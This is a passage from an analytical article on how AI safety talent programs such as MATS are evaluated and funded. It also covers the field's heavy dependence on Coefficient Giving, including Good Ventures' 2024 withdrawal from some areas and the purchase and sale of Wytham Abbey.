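| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

These answers are decent evidence that programs can change careers, but much weaker evidence of how often they do. Everyone who answered was already in the field or near it, so the survey can't show how many people went to the same groups and conferences and then did something else. A student club that changed 80 careers would do equally well in this table whether it had reached 100 people or 10,000.

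The 60% is probably too high for other reasons. Bergal's team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building. The people asking the questions worked for the funder, which may have reminded respondents of its grantees. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she doesn't give a corrected figure.

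Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* provides a partial outside check. When respondents chose what had most increased their ability to do good, personal contacts came first at 38.7%, followed by the 80,000 Hours website at 37.1%, and 25.6% chose effective altruism groups. So 80,000 Hours and local groups also do well in a survey the funder didn't run, though it covered the wider movement and the question wasn't about entering a particular field.

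The 2023 answers are also old, mostly reflecting 2020 to 2022, when MATS had run only its first few cohorts and Kairos did not exist. A count of six may therefore be a good result for MATS, but it is weak evidence of how well MATS works now that it takes about 100 fellows at a time. The answers also can't show whether Kairos will use $50 million well.

Bergal adds stories from nine people, which she says she cherry-picked to some extent. Some of them nearly took a different career. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He says a call with 80,000 Hours made him less perfectionist about AI safety careers and introduced him to people in the field. Elsewhere in her post, Bergal's colleague Julian Hazell says a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, but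 that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. Both men could have listed a funded program among their top four influences, but only Nanda seems likely to be someone the programs added to the field.

### What happened to MATS alumni

Training programs can at least track their graduates. In 2026 MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

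In an earlier report, Richards described a 2024 survey that 72 alumni of the first four cohorts answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among all alumni of those cohorts could be as low as about 36%, but only under the extreme assumption that nobody who didn't respond was doing this kind of work.

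Kidd, citing the same report, said that 78% of alumni thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organization he founded, would not have happened without it. But Thomas-Walters reports that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that people this motivated would mostly have found another way into the field. MATS may be very good at choosing people who will succeed.

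In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person more useful wherever they work. A better résumé or reference may just help one good candidate get a job ahead of another, though it also saves employers time.

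Thomas-Walters looked at 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be much alike. Programs already have the applicants' scores and could look up their later jobs. Most cohorts are too small for this on their own, so programs would have to pool their data.

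A commenter who had worked with the bootcamp ML4Good objected that comparing applicants near the cutoff would miss its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. When someone else made the same point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither the commenter nor Thomas-Walters has data to settle the question.

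Kidd said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the findings, so the funder may know more about c than outsiders do. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, MATS called its understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be" and said it wanted to measure what an extra fellow or mentor adds.

### Does the training help build more dangerous AI?

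People who learn to do AI safety research also learn skills that AI companies want. Some may end up doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and so bring the danger closer.

Only one respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey (1.4%) said they worked on capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni, two of whom had responded after the analysis. The line between safety and capabilities isn't always clear. One of the three described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and pretraining is the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. More recently, a commenter from MATS on Bergal's post said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. That means one in nine of the two groups combined work on capabilities, a much higher share than the 2024 survey suggested.

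Another commenter argued that even a much worse ratio of safety to capabilities recruits would be acceptable. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a program that sent 500 people to each side would reduce capabilities researchers' advantage from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But this would make the world safer only if each new safety researcher did more good than each new capabilities researcher did harm. That is plausible if safety is the more neglected side, but much less plausible if safety techniques mainly help companies build and sell stronger systems sooner.

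One commenter raised a historical version of the objection. Efforts to interest people in existential risk, the commenter wrote, led loosely speaking to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and if those count, capacity building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies should also credit it for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She thinks a world without the companies or the movement would have faced the same dangers a little later and with less preparation. She added that so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons that a few extra people make little difference to how fast it advances.

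That last point is convincing for an ordinary engineer but less so for the rare person who might found or transform a company, and these programs try hard to select exceptional people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, agreed with Bergal that the benefits have to be counted as broadly as the costs, but still found it plausible that the net effect was negative. He would judge programs by where they send people. He thinks bad programs mostly lead to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while good ones lead to work that helps others understand what is going on.

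### Will AI overtake the recruits?

Training takes time, and AI systems are quickly getting better at research. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never match the best AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to outdo top human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

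Others replied that most of the value of new people won't come from their research. Newcomers can explain the risks to the public, work on policy, or help governments and companies coordinate. The original commenter agreed that the argument is much weaker for this kind of work. Newcomers can also use AI tools to make up for inexperience. If that is right, short timelines are a reason to train a different mix of people, with fewer junior researchers.

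Bergal accepts the objection mainly for work with high school students. In other cases, she says, many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, some while still at university. The 2020 survey suggests that others take longer. Respondents had often taken two to four years to get from first hearing about these ideas to the kind of involvement that might lead an advisor to recommend them. Even at MATS, which takes people who are nearly ready, Kidd says the most important results usually come 6 to 18 months after fellows finish.

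## What are the objections to one funder supporting so much of the field?

Even if the training programs are worth their cost, they may leave the field too dependent on a few people's judgment. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down may find no other funder, and if its main donors change their minds, a whole line of work can lose its funding. Berger himself has called relying on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks.

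### How dependent is the field?

Many of the alternatives to Coefficient Giving are far smaller. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributes about $35 million a year. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund distribute about $10 million each, Manifund $6 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $3 million. Together, these five distribute about $64 million, less than a fifth of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025. Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, narrow the gap somewhat.

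The Long-Term Future Fund was also less independent than it looked. It is part of EA Funds, along with the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community-building projects. Both funds received money from Open Philanthropy and were chaired by Open Philanthropy employees, the Long-Term Future Fund by Bergal and the Infrastructure Fund by Max Daniel. In August 2023 EA Funds announced that it would separate from Open Philanthropy. Bergal and Daniel would step down, and for six months Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. The change ended the overlap in leadership, but Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of the money raised through the match.

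Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference campus in Berkeley, shows how dependence can affect a grantee. Habryka, who heads it, wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, which together provided roughly two-thirds of its 2022 funding, had since stopped funding it entirely.

### Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal

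In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Rapid expansion had left its leaders with too much to handle, and they wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had time for.

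The announcement did not name the areas, but grantees and commenters identified many of them: farmed invertebrates, wild animals, the moral status of digital minds, and building the rationality community (the people around LessWrong who try to improve how they reason). A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...* wrote that funding for the two animal areas had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent work. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. So 5% of Good Ventures' budget could make up most of the funding in a small field.

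Lightcone had begun losing Open Philanthropy's support by 2023. That year Open Philanthropy granted it $2.96 million over two years, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, but $370,000 of this was an exit grant for everything other than LessWrong and exploratory new projects. Habryka wrote that after the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would not accept any recommendation to fund Lightcone, because part of Lightcone's work was building the rationality community.

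He also wrote that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He was raising money at the time, but he could cite a cost-effectiveness estimate that Open Philanthropy had made from its 2020 survey. In that estimate, LessWrong cost about $46 per unit of weighted impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum.

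Good Ventures' withdrawal caused only some of Lightcone's troubles. Habryka says Lightcone shrank from $8 million a year to $3 million mainly in 2023, after FTX collapsed. The withdrawal made it much harder to recover. Private donors have kept Lightcone going, including Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who each gave $1 million in 2023. Donations almost exactly covered its net spending of $3.1 million in 2025, but Habryka then warned that he expected to close it if he raised less than $1.4 million for the following year.

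Moskovitz defended the decision at length in public and objected to readers who attributed it entirely to public relations. He said that each area also took up his attention, energy and political influence, and that he felt responsible for what his money paid for. He had tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but found that his first impressions didn't predict which grants he would regret. So he set broad limits, knowing that they would rule out some good projects, and hoped that donors who believed in those projects more would fund them.

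A better complaint than Moskovitz's refusal to fund some work is that the field had prepared so badly for it, since it's hard to argue that he owes anyone a grant. Habryka said he had worked for years on ways to bring in other donors, including the Lightspeed Grants program, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and discouraged it. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

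Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. Berger said Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider more right-of-center AI policy and some futurism case by case.

### Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million) for the Effective Ventures Foundation to buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, and to renovate and run it as a conference venue. The Centre for Effective Altruism was then part of the foundation, which is a charity. The house cost just under £15 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the project, and his wife also committed to cover a small part of the costs.

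Zabel investigated the grant and later published her reasons. When Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, her team had more funding than good uses for it and was experimenting with approving ready proposals by default. Survey respondents often named in-person events as a strong influence. Venues near the main hubs often cost $30,000–100,000 per event and could be hard to book, and organizers lost time learning a new building each time. Because Effective Ventures could resell the house, she estimated the real cost in the low millions of dollars. She thought it unlikely that most of the investment would be lost.

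She had doubts at the time. Cotton-Barratt did not want to run the place himself, refurbishment might cost more than he forecast, and the process may have moved too fast. She later regretted that the discussions had focused on how the purchase would affect Open Philanthropy's reputation rather than the wider community's. Berger, who was co-chief executive at the time of the grant, has also called it a mistake not to object. He hadn't foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would hurt the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it.

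Zabel was also on the board of Effective Ventures. She said that large funders often sit on the boards of organizations they support, that leaders of both organizations knew about her role, and that it was unpaid. She had joined partly because she and her colleagues thought it would fit well with investigating grants to the charity. In her explanation, she did not say whether she was already a trustee in November 2021.

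Being open and unpaid addresses the worry about personal gain, but the two roles can still conflict, because a trustee has to look after the charity's interests while a grant investigator has to ask whether the charity should get the money at all. After FTX failed, Zabel wrote that many of the board's problems also affected her main job, so she had urgent work to do in both roles.

Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the house in 2024, under a condition agreed before the purchase. Effective Ventures made the formal decision, but one commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* pointed out that refusing would have damaged its relationship with its main funder and forced it to find another way to fill a very large gap in its budget.

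Habryka suspected that public relations had driven the sale. Daniel, who evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy, replied that the venue's running costs clearly exceeded what its events were worth under the higher bar for grants after FTX, though he thought it would have comfortably passed the old bar. Public relations was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure he agreed with closing the venue, and guessed that keeping it open might have looked unwise by 2026 but wise by the early 2030s.

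The manor house sold for £5.95 million in November 2025, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). Guy Raveh put the loss at about £9 million and thought Effective Ventures had sold in a hurry. But the house had been on the market for 18 months, and Effective Ventures said it had lowered the price on the advice of property experts. The loss was about 60% of the purchase price, or roughly $12 million at the exchange rate used for the grant, far more than Zabel had expected.

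Critics had also asked what else the money could have funded. *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey* calculated that a tenth of the purchase price would have kept three small organizations going for several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy thought it had enough money for both the house and such groups. After 2022 it no longer did, and by then much of the money was tied up in a building that was hard to sell.

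### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp organizes teams of newcomers to work on AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy declined to fund it, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the public stances of one of its leaders would have made a grant "political suicide", however good the program was.

Rose, who had evaluated the camp for funding, denied that its leadership's involvement in protests by the group Stop AI was a factor. He said his team had made its decision before the post the commenter cited. He also thought it quite unlikely that a leader's involvement in protests would, on its own, be a significant factor in his team's decision to fund any AI safety talent program.

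Rose is in the best position to know what happened, and the commenter offered no evidence beyond the general political risk. But Rose did not say in that reply why his team had turned the camp down, so outsiders can't check the decision. This would matter less if the funder had several large competitors, because applicants and observers could compare its decision with another funder's.

### Do grantees keep their criticism to themselves?

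Anyone hoping for a grant has a reason not to criticize the people who award it. It is hard to show how often people withhold criticism for this reason, because the criticism usually stays private.

There is some evidence of a wider effect. When Habryka described how people around him had reacted to the 2024 withdrawal, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended it and offered to try to reduce it. Daniel has described a subtler effect on Open Philanthropy's staff. He expected senior decision-makers, possibly including Tuna and Moskovitz, to look unusually hard at any recommendation to keep funding Wytham, and wrote that this probably affected how much time he was willing to spend looking for ways to save it.

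None of these accounts identifies a grantee who withheld a particular criticism to protect a grant, so the claim that grantees do this is still an inference. Some grantees do speak up. One commenter, who disclosed that he led an organization funded by Open Philanthropy, criticized the sale of Wytham. Habryka is a weaker counterexample because he made many of his harshest criticisms when he had little funding left to lose.

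Grants can also shape opinion without frightening anyone. One commenter on the 2024 withdrawal knew people who took how Open Philanthropy divided its budget as a conclusion about which problems mattered most, and thought they should adopt the same priorities. But the budget also reflects the donors' personal preferences, so it is a poor guide for someone who doesn't share them.

### Will new donors help?

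Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice the previous year's figure. It began working with other funders at scale only in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. Its partnerships team has since grown from two people to ten. Berger did not say how much of the outside money went to AI safety or capacity building.

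Money from other donors makes the organization less dependent on Good Ventures, but grantees may still rely on the organization as much as before. Habryka argued that a large new donor should set up separately, because staff would otherwise keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation even when spending someone else's money. Moskovitz thought other donors would make the staff more independent of him, since his power came from the lack of alternatives rather than from formal control. He said he would be happy to leave the board. Berger expects that working with more donors will also tempt his staff to be more cautious, which could make it harder for unusual projects to get funding from any of those donors.

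Much of the new money may come from AI companies' staff and shareholders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on those companies' valuations.

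Donors who still hold shares would lose money if safety work slowed the companies down. Those who have sold their shares have less at stake, though they may still share their former colleagues' views. A market crash could also shrink many donors' wealth at once. But if AI keeps advancing quickly, valuations will probably be high, and safety work would have plenty of money when the field most needs it. The new donors would probably protect the field from a change of mind by Tuna and Moskovitz, but leave it more dependent on the fortunes of one industry.

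### Are grantmakers now scarcer than money?

Coefficient Giving's staff say that AI safety has too few grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Coefficient Giving has about 33 AI grantmakers, judging by the size of its capacity-building team and that team's share of the total. If both counts define the job the same way, more than half of the world's AI safety grantmakers work for Coefficient Giving.

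A commenter on Muehlhauser's post found the shortage puzzling and named five established organizations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that an organization might have a funding gap because the extra work fell below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because staff hadn't had time to look at it. Some groups also wanted a wider range of funders, but money from elsewhere was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's, so those groups, at least, are still short of money.

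More grantmakers would not help much if there were too few good projects. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants, agreed that a staff shortage had held back his team's giving. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Austin Chen of Manifund similarly says in *Podcast: Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that when money is plentiful, the scarce things are organizations, projects, people and good ideas.

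The commenter who named the five organizations also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes millions of dollars by hiring people for a month or two to assess applications. Muehlhauser answered that his new hires would spend most of their time on the slower work of identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them. That work would also give Coefficient Giving's staff more influence, because they would choose which organizations get started as well as which get funded.
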